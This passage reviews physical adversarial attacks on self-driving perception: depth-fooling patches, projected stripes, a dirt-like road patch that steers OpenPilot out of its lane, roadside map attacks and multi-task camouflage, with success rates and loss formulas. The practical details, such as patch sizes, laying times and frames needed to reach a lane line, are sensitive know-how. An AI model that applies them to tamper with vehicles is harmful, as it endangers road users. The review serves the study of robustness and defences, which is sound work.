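The patches usually worked on the network they were designed on but rarely on another. Errors affected less than a tenth of the patch's pixels in 85% of the network pairs when the attack targeted feature extraction, and in all of them when it targeted either of the last two stages. Designing a patch on several networks at once helped against detectors but made no clear difference here.

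The team's alternative, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of simple features, including shape, holes, colour, texture, stripe direction and blur, instead of adjusting individual pixels. A learning program tries combinations and keeps those that cause the most errors. The attacker needs the network's output but no information about its inner workings, and can also run the search on a network other than the target.

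PatchHunter's patterns transferred much better. They caused errors in more than half of the patch's pixels in 60% of the pairs, compared with at most 3% for the pixel-by-pixel patches. The best patterns usually had repeated blocks, many holes and sharp edges, but the best pattern for one network had no repetition, and the best patterns for two others had no holes.

Xing and colleagues also found that patches with clear gaps worked on networks they had not used to design the patches. A pattern that makes two places look alike should confuse any matching method to some extent, while fine texture may work because of a peculiarity of one network.

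PatchHunter's error rates count every error above a threshold equally, so they don't measure how dangerous the mistakes are. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. With the example cameras, an error just above that limit could turn 20 metres into 21.6, which is unlikely to cause a crash but would count the same as an estimate of 60 metres. In physical tests with stereo cameras on an unmanned ground vehicle, more than 40% of the patch's pixels were wrong even in poor light, compared with almost none for the pixel-by-pixel patches. These tests confirm that the pattern works outside a simulation, but the percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the errors were.

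### Covering the whole car

Zhao, Huai and colleagues wanted to make the car disappear completely from the depth map. Older attacks made the target seem extremely far away, which can leave a visible outline where its depth differs from the surroundings. The team instead optimised the upper and lower parts of the car separately, so that each matched the depth of the background around it.

In tests on five networks in the CARLA simulator, this camouflage altered the estimated depth of 55% to 60% of the car's pixels, compared with 8% to 18% for two earlier stereo patches. A following car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, hit the camouflaged car in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 4% to 17% for the patches. The following car never hit a car with ordinary paint or a random pattern, so busy colours alone did not cause the collisions.

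The physical test is less convincing because the researchers used a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale and photographed it with two phones. The camouflage still blended into the background in the depth map, but the test didn't cover a full-size wrap, real traffic or a production car's cameras.

### A half-second error in a real driving test

Most recently, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to change the distances that commercial stereo cameras estimated to real obstacles. On the popular ZED2, the largest shifts made an obstacle seem 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. The patterns also affected the RealSense D435, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar.

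In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. Tests in the CARLA simulator showed that the attack could also work at speeds of up to 40 km/h. An error that makes an obstacle seem closer only has to last a short time to cause braking. An attacker would probably have to keep up the error for longer to hide the real distance of a lead vehicle.

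The attackers in the driving test projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle instead of using a sticker, and the pattern made part of the vehicle seem closer, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An attacker can switch a projector on at the right moment, and its light adds contrast that a print may lack in shade. The test shows that the projected pattern can cause braking, but a printed version might not work as reliably.

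### Whether plain stripes are an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised to mislead a neural network. Some of PatchHunter's designs are just solid shapes with holes, but they all qualify because a search program chose them by the errors they caused. The patterns from DepthVanish also qualify.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not need adversarial machine learning to choose their ordinary stripes, which also fool conventional algorithms that contain no neural network. Putting the stripes on a van to make a car brake is still a physical attack, but a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, therefore describes the problem as one of safety as well as security.

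The distinction affects the choice of defence. Software that looks for unusual textures may ignore a striped fence, and training on optimised patches may not prepare a network for it. The researchers propose checking the matching scores instead. If several disparities fit almost equally well, the software can mark the match as ambiguous rather than choose a wrong distance. This check applies whether or not the pattern is malicious. But it may leave a gap in the depth map where the car still needs a distance, which would have to come from another sensor or the surrounding pixels.

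### How 3D detectors inherit the error

A planner needs each object's position on the road, its size and the direction it is facing, which per-pixel distances alone don't provide. A *3D detector* provides these as a box in space for each object. Some detectors first convert the depth map into a cloud of points, called pseudo-lidar because it resembles the output of a laser scanner.

For a pixel u columns to the right of the image centre, the point's sideways position is:

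X = u × Z / f

A wrong distance therefore also moves the point sideways. A van 150 pixels wide in the image would appear 2 metres wide if the software placed it 20 metres away, but 2.8 metres wide at 28 metres. If every pixel had the same proportional error, the points would still form the shape of a van, only larger and further away. But a patch usually causes uneven errors, which scatter the points and destroy the shape the detector has learned to recognise.

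Cheng and colleagues measured this effect by passing their depth maps to PointPillars, a detector designed for lidar data. In the digital scenes, a patch covering a ninth of the vehicle's rear made the detector miss the vehicle in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the depth network. On the road, PointPillars detected the vehicle in 90.7% of frames without the patch and 5.2% with it. The researchers had optimised the patch only against the depth network, so PointPillars failed because of the bad data it received. A separate detector using the camera image might still have found the car, although some attacks are designed to fool both.

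Other 3D detectors work without first calculating a depth map. Some project possible 3D object positions into the camera images and use the features found there to predict a box. A patch can't mislead these detectors by corrupting a depth map. But with one camera, they still estimate distance from size, position and context, and a patch could affect those cues directly.

Bird's-eye-view detectors combine features from several cameras on an overhead map of the ground. Some use estimated depth to place each feature on the map, so a wrong estimate can put part of a van in the wrong place or spread it over several places. Others project each map position back into the images and need no separate depth estimate. The same image feature can then contribute to many positions along one line of sight, and the network has to infer which of them contains the van.

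A bird's-eye view is therefore not a defence in itself, because the design may still depend on estimated depth. It could help where cameras overlap, since a second view may conflict with the wrong depth estimate. Earlier frames could also help, because the car's own movement shows nearby stationary objects from new positions. They are less useful for a lead vehicle at a constant distance, which hardly changes in the image between frames. The fall in detection that Cheng and colleagues found applies to the pseudo-lidar design, in which the detector receives only the corrupted depth. Detection may fall less in designs that also use image features.

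## Finding the lane

An error in lane detection affects where a car steers, whereas errors in detection and distance mostly affect when it brakes. The large road patch mentioned earlier is still the best-studied attack on lane detection, but its designers never laid it at full size in front of a moving car.

### From lane points to steering

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of lane network by how they represent painted lines. One type labels every pixel as lane line or background. Another finds separate points and joins them up. A third adjusts ready-made lines to fit the image, a fourth chooses the most likely position of the line in each row of pixels, and the fifth outputs the coefficients of a curve directly.

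OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars, is one system that turns this output into steering. Sato and colleagues describe a version from December 2019. Its network processes a cropped camera image and a summary of the previous frame 20 times a second, and outputs the left and right lane lines and a predicted driving path. Each of the three consists of 192 points, one for every metre of road ahead, with an uncertainty value for each point and a confidence value for the whole line. The total is (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame.

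The software fits a smooth curve to each row of points. It then averages the predicted path with the midline between the two lane lines, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. A controller calculates the steering angle that best keeps the car on this path at its current speed.

Suppose the car is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide. If the network places both lane lines 0.6 metres too far left at a point 30 metres ahead, the midline there also moves 0.6 metres left, and the car starts to steer left. If the network misplaces only one line by that amount, the midline moves 0.3 metres.

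An attacker gains little by lowering the network's confidence in a lane line, as hiding attacks do with an object's scores, because the software can give that line less weight or hand control back to the driver. The attacker needs the network to output lines that bend the wrong way while its confidence in them stays high.

### How many frames it takes

A car can't immediately follow a sudden bend in the path. In the tested set-up, the steering wheel could turn at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between camera frames. Even if a patch fooled the system in one frame and the controller set a target of 90 degrees, the wheel would turn only 1.25 degrees before the next frame.

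This barely moves the car sideways. A car like the Toyota RAV4 in the study typically has axles 2.65 metres apart and front wheels that turn by one-sixteenth of the steering wheel's angle. With these values, turning the steering wheel by 1.25 degrees turns the front wheels by 0.078 degrees. At 45 mph, the car travels about one metre before the next frame and moves about 0.26 millimetres sideways, which agrees with the 0.3-millimetre limit mentioned earlier.

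To reach the line of a 3.6-metre highway lane, a car 2.13 metres wide has to move 0.735 metres, or about 2,450 times as far. But it needs far fewer than 2,450 frames, because the steering angle builds up from one frame to the next. If the steering turns at its maximum rate, the drift grows with the cube of time:

y = v² × r × t³ / (6 × w)

Here y is the sideways drift, v is the car's speed, r is the rate at which the front wheels turn (in radians per second), t is the time and w is the distance between the axles. For the example car at 45 mph, the formula gives:

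| Time under attack | Camera frames | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 5 | 1 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 | 9 cm |
| 0.75 seconds | 15 | 29 cm |
| 1 second | 20 | 69 cm |

The car would reach the lane line after about 15 consecutive frames in a narrow local lane and about 20 in a highway lane. A real car would take somewhat longer, since the formula ignores tyre slip and steering delays. An attack that works for only a few frames is harmless, because the car is only about a centimetre off course and can steer back at the next correct frame.

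### Bending the lane with a dirty patch

Sato and colleagues were the first to systematically study attacks on lane centering on roads with painted lines. Their patch looks like an asphalt repair with pale dirt on it. The dirt pattern could only lighten the patch's grey base colour, had to stay darker than the lane paint and could change at most half of the patch's pixels. The patch is 5.4 metres wide, which is wider than a lane, so the team redrew the real lane lines wherever it covered them. The lane still looks straight to a driver.

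The patch design had to account for the car's movement. If the car steers left, its camera turns left too, and the patch appears elsewhere in the next frame. The researchers started with a recorded drive along the target road and converted each frame into a view from above. They pasted in the patch, ran the driving software and used a simple motion model to calculate where the resulting steering would take the car. They then shifted and rotated the next frame to match. This gave them the images that a car under attack would record, without driving the road again at every step of the search.

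The search also needed a loss with usable gradients. The steering angle would be the obvious choice, but gradients can't easily pass through the controller that calculates it. The team used the slope of the centre path instead. In simplified form, an attack to the left looks for:

max over p of Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

In this formula, p is the pattern, ρₜ is the centre path in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) is the slope of that path at distance d ahead. On a straight path the slope is zero everywhere, so increasing the sum bends the path to the left. An attack to the right makes the sum as negative as possible. Another term in the full loss keeps the pattern faint.

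The researchers tested the attack on 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car both left and right in each clip, which gave 80 scenarios. With the faintest of three patterns, the simulated car reached the lane line within the 2.5-second limit in 97.5% of scenarios, taking 0.903 seconds on average. With the two stronger patterns, the attack always succeeded and took about 0.89 seconds. These times are close to those in the steering calculation, so the patch probably kept the steering turning at nearly its maximum rate.

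The table compares the attack with two simpler ones on the same area of road. One used the same loss but averaged it over random viewpoints in a single frame, without the motion model. The other was a solid white line in the most effective position the team could find.

| Length of area | Dirty patch | Random viewpoints | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
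| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50.0% | 53.8% |

Testing a sign pattern from random viewpoints while designing it is usually enough to keep it working as the car moves, but this method worked poorly here because it doesn't account for how the car reacts. Shorter patches also leave less time for the drift to build up. The car started 7 metres before the patch, so at 45 mph it would reach the end of a 12-metre patch in 0.94 seconds.

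### Would it work on a real road?

Sato and colleagues never tested a printed patch with a moving car, but they tested the steps of the attack separately. To test the camera step, they printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of them. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, it stayed above 20 degrees at all 12 light levels they tested, from very dim to an overcast midday. They did not test direct sunlight, which can be a hundred times brighter.

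In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a concrete barrier on a highway or an oncoming truck on a local road in every run. The car started from different positions in the lane, including near its edges.

The real-car trials took place on a dead-end road, in a 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph. The researchers replaced the lane network's output with false lines recorded in the simulator, instead of laying a patch. The Camry hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten trials without it.

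The car's other safety functions did not prevent the collisions. The lane departure warning uses the same lane detection as the steering, so it gave no alarm. The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never engaged, perhaps because Toyota designed it to act only when a collision is extremely likely. The obstacles were also cardboard, which reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier or truck might have triggered the brakes. The trials are good evidence that false lane lines can steer a real car into an obstacle, but they did not test whether a printed patch would produce those lines.

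The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network, has recorded the target road beforehand and can predict the victim's speed. It assumes free-flowing traffic, with no vehicle close ahead to hide the patch. Patterns designed on one of three OpenPilot versions worked on the others 63% of the time on average. The three networks differ in design but come from the same project, so this is weak evidence about whether the patterns would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac.

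The size of the patch is a more serious obstacle. At full length, it covers about 194 square metres. Eight separate pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, still succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, and six pieces succeeded in 76.3%. The researchers estimate from videos of adhesive road repairs that two people could lay one piece in 5 to 10 seconds. An attacker could therefore work in short gaps between cars, but would still have to cover about 104 square metres of public road with the eight pieces without being stopped.

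Drivers might not notice the danger in time. In an online survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the most visible pattern began to affect the car. The team also tested five simple filters, including blurring and image compression, but each stopped the attack only at settings that also disrupted normal driving.

Another limitation is that the newest lane network in the study dates from 2019, so the study's success rates may not apply to the versions of OpenPilot that people use today.

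### Stickers, shadows and newer networks

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent had already fooled a production car in 2019 with plain white stickers. According to Sato and colleagues, Tesla's Autopilot followed a false lane line made of these stickers on a stretch of road without lane markings. On marked roads, the white lines in the table above were much less effective, even though the shortest area was 12 metres long and Tencent's line was less than 5. Tencent therefore fooled a real car, but in an easier situation that lane centering isn't designed for.

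An attacker can also make false lines without putting anything on the road. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks that block part of the sunlight to cast shadows that look like lane markings. These attacks work only at certain times of day and in the right weather.

Natural shadows can also mislead lane networks, without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested seven networks in simulated scenes with 14 kinds of natural disturbance, including shadows, reflections, tyre marks and cracks. Accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 7.2 points with shadows. Two newer designs, LaneFormer and CLRNet, remained the most accurate, but LaneFormer lost 5.3 points and CLRNet lost 4.7, about as much as the older designs.

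Recent work offers less evidence about optimised patches. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a driving benchmark, reports digital attacks on lane detection but physical patches only against object detection. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulates the effect of lane patches by changing the network's output directly. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), ordinary traffic cones fooled the lane network LaneATT in 57% of 100 photographs taken on closed roads, but the attackers had first tampered with its training data, which someone who only lays a patch can't do. None of these results shows whether a current production car would follow a printed pattern out of a marked lane.

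### Why lane accuracy misleads

The usual accuracy score counts points as correct if they are off by up to 20 pixels, so it can stay high despite a shift that matters for steering. If a network places every point on both lines 15 pixels too far left, it still scores 100%, but with the example camera used earlier, the centre path is 0.3 metres too far left at a distance of 30 metres. If the controller steers towards that point, the car will settle about 0.3 metres off centre, enough to touch the line of a narrow local lane.

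Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Of their four groups of disturbances, road damage reduced accuracy the least, by 2.6 points. But when they ran OpenPilot in a simulator at 45 mph, road damage pushed the car more than 0.285 metres off course in 92% of frames. In one scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from other networks and the driving test included only two scenes with road damage.

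The team also built a tabletop track for a small robot steered by LaneATT. The robot completed 32 of 40 runs on a clean track but only 9 of 40 with shadows or simulated road damage. It could only choose left, right or straight ahead every half second, so the result can't be applied directly to cars.

Sato and Chen define the drift measure from their comparison of four networks as:

end-to-end lateral deviation = max over t of |Lₜ − Cₜ|

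Here Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t and Cₜ is the position of the lane centre. The measure is the largest value within one second. Unlike accuracy, it accounts for how an error in one frame changes the next.

Other metrics judge detected lines by how much error a car could tolerate. *LSM* (2024), a lane safety metric by Gamerdinger and colleagues, sets the permitted error according to the widths of the lane and vehicle. It penalises a sideways error only if the error continues for a minimum distance, which fits the finding that a single bad frame does little harm.

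*EPSM* (2025) adapts this metric. If the average error is large, the score also accounts for how fast the car would hit oncoming traffic. A detected lane that strays into the opposite lane therefore scores worse than one that strays by the same amount towards an empty shoulder. But the average gives near and distant points equal weight, a flaw it shares with the accuracy score.

### Misleading the map from the roadside

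Some newer systems combine images from several cameras to draw an overhead map of the surroundings, including road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, instead of only finding lines in the front camera's image. The planner uses this map, built through *online map construction*, to choose a path. Lou and colleagues attacked such systems with a patch on a board beside the road, which avoids having to lay a large pattern in traffic.

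The researchers exploited mapping networks' tendency to draw symmetrical roads. Even without an attack, the network MapTR drew a symmetrical road in 31 of 100 scenes where one edge turned away and the other ran straight, as at a fork, and VectorMapNet did so in 60. They attribute this partly to the training data, in which such scenes are a minority, and partly to the way the networks use one road edge as a clue to the other. If something disrupts the view of the turning edge, the network tends to copy the straight one.

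The team used full knowledge of MapTR to optimise the position and pattern of a 3-by-2-metre patch. One version was meant to make a turning disappear from the map, and the other to make the mapped road edge turn too early. They also tried a bright flashlight, which needs no pattern. The table shows how often a missing turning kept the planner from reaching at least one of its goals, and how often an early turn led it to plan a path across the real road edge.

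| Result | No attack | Patch, random search for position | Optimised patch | Flashlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unreachable | 27% | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| Path crosses road edge | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% |

The optimised patch added 17 percentage points to the first rate and 11 to the second. Much of the unreachable-goal rate comes from the network's ordinary mistakes.

Map accuracy was a poor predictor of unsafe paths. The early-turn patch lowered average precision for road edges only from 48.9% to 44.2%, yet it doubled the share of scenes with an unsafe path. In the flashlight tests, a more general search method reduced precision slightly more than the team's own method but produced fewer unsafe paths (21% versus 27%).

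The researchers then tested printed patches one metre square on closed roads, using a vehicle with six cameras. The turning disappeared from the map in seven of eight scenes with a patch, compared with one scene without a patch. The early-turn attack worked in only two of eight scenes. In two further scenes at night, the patches failed because they were barely visible to the cameras.

These physical tests measured the map at one position in each scene, not how a car would drive with it. The effect also fades once the car passes the patch, so software that keeps updating its map may have time to correct the mistake. Attacks designed on MapTR partly transferred to VectorMapNet, raising its unreachable-goal rate by up to 15 points but not noticeably increasing unsafe paths. Additional training on asymmetrical roads lowered MapTR's unreachable-goal rate under attack by up to 11 points.

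## Experiments that attack several tasks at once

The single-task results have no common scale, so we can't use them to tell which task is easier to attack. An experiment that keeps the attacker, the scene or the network the same for several tasks allows a fairer comparison. Most such experiments cover object detection, depth estimation and *semantic segmentation*, in which a network labels every pixel as road, vehicle, building or another class.

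### One network with four outputs

Some driving systems save computing time by using one network for several tasks. A shared *encoder* extracts features from the image, and a separate *decoder* for each task turns them into an output. An attack that corrupts the shared features could therefore harm every task. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sobh, Hamed and colleagues, 2021) tested this on OmniDet, a network for wide-angle car cameras that estimates distance, segments the image, picks out moving objects and detects road users, traffic signs and traffic lights.

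They attacked one task at a time by adding faint noise to the whole image in 50 small steps, and measured all four outputs on 100 images. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew the network and wanted to cause an error of any kind. The distance column gives the error relative to the network's estimate for the clean image, and the other columns give the percentage change in score.

| Attacked task | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
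|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14% | −3% | −13% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −87% | −5% | −38% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11% | −26% | −19% |
| Detection | 0.012 | −5% | −2% | −40% |

Attacking segmentation harmed detection almost as much as attacking detection itself. Segmentation also looks like the most exposed task, but detection suffered more when the researchers aimed for particular errors. Trying to raise or lower the detector's confidence reduced the detection score by 72%, while trying to erase vehicles or road from the segmentation reduced the segmentation score by 32%.

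Motion detection looks robust partly because it compares two frames and the researchers altered only one of them, whereas a printed patch would appear in both. Object detection was sensitive to almost any change. Slightly blurring the clean images lowered its score by 34%, compared with 4% for segmentation.

The researchers altered the whole image digitally, so these results are weak evidence about patches, but they do show how errors can spread through a shared network. In *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) point out that developers now routinely build many applications on the same pre-trained networks, and that the effect of attacks across those applications is still largely unexplored.

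### One pattern against two networks

A patch can also attack two separate networks if the attacker optimises it against both. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that resembles a manhole cover and makes an empty road look blocked. They wanted the depth network Monodepth2 to place the cover very close to the camera, and the segmentation network DDRNet to label it as an obstacle, such as a wall or a person. They had full knowledge of both networks and tested the patches on images from the CARLA simulator.

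| Pattern on the road | Average depth error on the patch | Road pixels on the patch that DDRNet mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manhole cover | 3% | 0% |
| Designed against depth | 43% | 0% |
| Designed against segmentation | 5% | 96% |
| Designed against both | 43% | 96% |

The combined patch was as effective against each network as a patch designed for that network alone. Each single-task patch hardly affected the other task, probably because Monodepth2 and DDRNet don't share an encoder.

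The 43% and the 96% in the table aren't directly comparable, because the first is an error in distance and the second is a share of pixels. The size of the affected area is easier to compare, but which task is more affected depends on the networks. With Monodepth2 and DDRNet, the area with large depth errors was 2.3 times the size of the patch, while the mislabelled area was about the same size as the patch. With a patch designed against two other networks, DepthHints and ICNet, the affected area was 0.8 times the size of the patch for depth and 3 times for segmentation.

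Both attacks also worked only at very short range. As a simulated car approached, the patch began to affect depth estimation at 2.4 metres and segmentation at 2.2 metres. At 30 mph, a car covers 2.4 metres in 0.18 seconds, so it would be driving over the patch before it could respond.

### Does an attack on detection also change depth?

In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) measured how attacks transfer between detection and depth estimation. They represented a car as thousands of small coloured blobs in 3D and adjusted each blob's colour, position, size, rotation and opacity, with a penalty for changing the car's shape. They designed attacks on three detectors and three depth networks, then tried each attack on the other task.

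Attacks on detection increased depth error by 17.1% on average, while attacks on depth reduced the detectors' average precision by 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer about three times as strongly from detection to depth as from depth to detection.

Their comparison with older attacks found the opposite asymmetry. Five earlier attacks on detection raised the depth error by only 0.3% on average. Three earlier attacks on depth lowered the average precision of detection from 74.7% to 59.2%, a relative fall of 21%. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on how researchers design the attacks, and does not show that one task is inherently more exposed.

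BiTAA's result may be due to the different goals of its attacks. The detection attack is designed to push the detector's confidence as low as possible, but the depth attack is designed to produce a fixed shift of at most about 10%, which would make a car at 20 metres seem to be at about 22. An attack with so small a target shift may change the car's appearance too little to disturb a detector. The combined attack, which has the same limit, raised the depth error by only 6%, less than the detection attacks did as a side effect.

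The percentages also don't show which error would matter more to a driver. Without an attack, the average depth error was 18.8% of the true distance. A 17.1% increase raises it to about 22%, which adds roughly 0.6 metres of error for a car 20 metres away. A 5.6% fall in average precision takes it from 74.7% to about 70.5%.

Results also varied widely between networks. An attack on the depth network DPT lowered the precision of the detector SSD by 19%, while an attack on Monodepth2 lowered Faster R-CNN's by less than 1%. For a physical test, the researchers attached printed patterns to a 1:30 model car and photographed it with a phone. The detector classified the car as an umbrella or a sink in some views, and the depth estimates also shifted, but the paper shows only four viewpoints and gives no success rate.

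### When two attacks conflict

Attacking several tasks at once does not always work as smoothly as it did for the manhole cover. At each step of the search, each network's gradient shows how to change the pattern to fool that network. In a *gradient conflict*, a change that helps the attack on one network hinders the attack on another.

Suppose a pattern has only two adjustable values. The best change against a detector is (3, 1), and the best change against a depth network is (−2, 1). With equal weights, the attacker adds them and gets (1, 2). To find how much this step helps against each network, multiply the matching values and add the results:

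detector: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

depth network: −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0

The step helps against the detector but makes no progress against the depth network.

Liu and colleagues, whose vehicle camouflage worked on several types of detector, ran into this problem when they added other tasks. They solve it by rotating the gradients until they are at right angles and scaling them to equal length. In the example, the two changes become (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), apart from a common scale factor. Their sum is (0.2, 1.4), which scores 2 against the detector and 1 against the depth network, so the combined change advances both attacks.

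The method applies this correction separately to each small tile of the pattern, because two networks may agree on the roof but conflict on a door.

The researchers paired the detector Swin-T with the segmentation network KNet, and then with DPT. For segmentation, they measured the overlap between the pixels labelled as car and the car's true area. Lower precision, lower overlap and a higher depth error all mean a stronger attack.

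| Camouflage designed against | Weighting | Swin-T precision | KNet overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network (ordinary car) | – | 93.8% | 83.8% | – |
| Two detectors | corrected | 41.5% | 71.4% | 7.9 |
| Swin-T and KNet | equal | 57.1% | 59.4% | – |
| Swin-T and KNet | corrected | 46.6% | 37.9% | – |
| Swin-T and DPT | equal | 64.5% | – | 20.4 |
| Swin-T and DPT | corrected | 46.1% | – | 56.7 |

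Correcting the conflict strengthened both attacks in each pair. It lowered Swin-T's precision by a further 18 points when the second task was depth, compared with 11 points when it was segmentation. This suggests that detection conflicts more with depth than with segmentation. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to detection and segmentation relying on similar visual features, while depth networks rely more on the broad layout of the scene.

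The paper tests only one pair of networks for each combination. The losses also have different scales, so equal weights may have favoured one task by accident. The last two columns can't be compared because the paper gives no unit for the depth error.

The effect of the camouflage designed against two detectors also depended heavily on the network. The camouflage reduced the overlap from 85% to 55% for the segmentation network MaskFormer, but only from 84% to 80% for SAN, another segmentation network.

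None of this explains why the manhole cover avoided a conflict. It may have been easier to design because it only had to work at close range and from roughly one direction, while the camouflage had to work from all sides.

### The same billboards for four tasks

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to giving the attacker the same means against each task. The tool puts patches on roadside billboards or the back of a truck in the CARLA simulator and creates test images for segmentation, 2D object detection, depth estimation with one camera, and 3D detection with two cameras.

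The researchers designed a separate patch for each network, with full knowledge of how that network worked. They used 100 images of each scene to design the patch and 50 to test it. The test images with and without the patch were otherwise identical. The billboards had room for a patch of 3.7 by 7.4 metres.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2022), gives results for seven networks in ten scenes, nine with billboards and one with the truck. The table shows averages calculated from those results. A stronger attack raises the depth error, which is in metres, and lowers the other scores, which are percentages.

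| Task | Network | Score without patch | Average change, all scenes | Change with patch on truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | DDRNet | 32.8 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Segmentation | BiSeNet | 25.5 | −5.9 | −4.5 |
| Detection | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Detection | RetinaNet | 20.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Depth, one camera | AdaBins | 14.7 m | +6.5 m | +1.2 m |
| Depth, one camera | GLPDepth | 12.8 m | +5.0 m | +0.2 m |
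| 3D detection, two cameras | Stereo R-CNN | 51.9 | −8.5 | −0.1 |

The patches increased the depth error by 39% to 45% but hardly changed the detectors' precision. Nesti and colleagues warn against concluding from this that depth estimation is far more exposed than detection. They found visible errors in the detectors' output even where precision barely fell, and they call for better measures.

A likely reason is that the scores cover different parts of the image. The depth error includes pixels on and near the billboard, where a patch should have the most effect, while a detector's precision is measured on vehicles and people, which may be elsewhere in the scene.

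The truck results are more relevant to a car following another vehicle, but they show little effect on most networks. The back of a vehicle can still be an effective surface for an attack, since Cheng and colleagues caused large depth errors with a patch there on a real road. They measured the error on the vehicle, while the CARLA tests average it over the image. The truck patch also had to work all over the simulated town, whereas each billboard patch was designed for one location.

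### Does the larger loss show the more exposed task?

Researchers could rank tasks by how much their scores fell only if they gave the attacker the same capabilities against each task, used comparable scores, designed the attacks equally well and chose networks of similar quality.

A fair comparison between tasks needs patches of equal size, because size can change the result considerably. In the CARLA scenes with two billboards, the patches increased AdaBins' depth error by an average of 11.3 metres, compared with 5.1 metres in scenes with one. The locations also differed, so the extra area may not explain the whole difference. But equal area would be an artificial standard on the road, because a stop sign is too small for a 27-square-metre patch and an attacker using a billboard has no reason to limit the patch to the size of a sign.

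Turning the scores into percentages doesn't make them comparable. Precision can't fall by more than 100%, but a depth error can grow without limit. The percentage also depends on the starting point. An extra metre of depth error is a 100% increase for a network that is normally off by one metre, but only 7% for one that is normally off by 15 metres.

It is harder to check whether the attacks on each task were equally well designed, as a comparison of sign detection with distance estimation shows. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally altered images of stop signs to attack the detector YOLOv8, and the area around the lead vehicle in driving videos to attack OpenPilot's network. They used the same three methods on both tasks, plus one specialised method for each.

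| Attack | Average precision for stop signs | Average distance error within 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 0.3 m |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 72.7% | 18.3 m |
| Auto-PGD (many gradient steps) | 95.1% | 34.5 m |
| Specialised method | 89.0% | 29.6 m |

Sign detection appears more exposed than distance estimation under random noise, but less exposed under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD normally produces stronger attacks than FGSM because it refines the changes over many steps, and it did so against distance estimation. Against sign detection, however, it was less effective than random noise, which uses no knowledge of the network. The sign result therefore probably reflects the attack's setup, such as the size of the change allowed, more than the detector's robustness.

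Their defences were just as specific to the task. Randomly resizing and padding the images reduced the distance error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 5 metres at close range. But it slightly lowered precision for signs under the same attack, and it made vehicles 60 to 80 metres away seem about 21 metres too close.

Poor test methods can also distort results within a single task. *ALLUDE* (2026), which introduces a common test system for attacks, warns that inconsistencies in existing evaluations make attacks look stronger than they are and defences look weaker.

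The choice of networks can also decide the ranking. On the same billboards, BiSeNet lost twice as many points as DDRNet, although both do segmentation. The manhole attack caused depth errors of between 24% and 43%, depending on which depth and segmentation networks it targeted together. With only one or two networks per task, a difference between tasks may just be due to the networks chosen. The CARLA networks also performed poorly without any patch, partly because simulated images differ from the photographs used to train them.

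### Which pairs of tasks researchers have compared

Sign recognition, vehicle detection, depth estimation and lane detection form six pairs. These studies report separate scores for both tasks in only two pairs, vehicle detection with depth estimation and sign recognition with distance estimation, and neither comparison supports a general ranking. The more dependable finding for the first pair is that one pattern can attack both tasks, with little loss in the attack on vehicle detection if the attacker resolves the gradient conflict.

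OmniDet detects both signs and vehicles, but Sobh and colleagues combine them in one detection score, so their results can't separate the two tasks.

None of these studies compares lane detection with another task. OmniDet's segmentation includes lanes and kerbs, but its published score is an average over all classes. The manhole patch makes a network classify road as an obstacle, which is a different error from bending a detected lane line.

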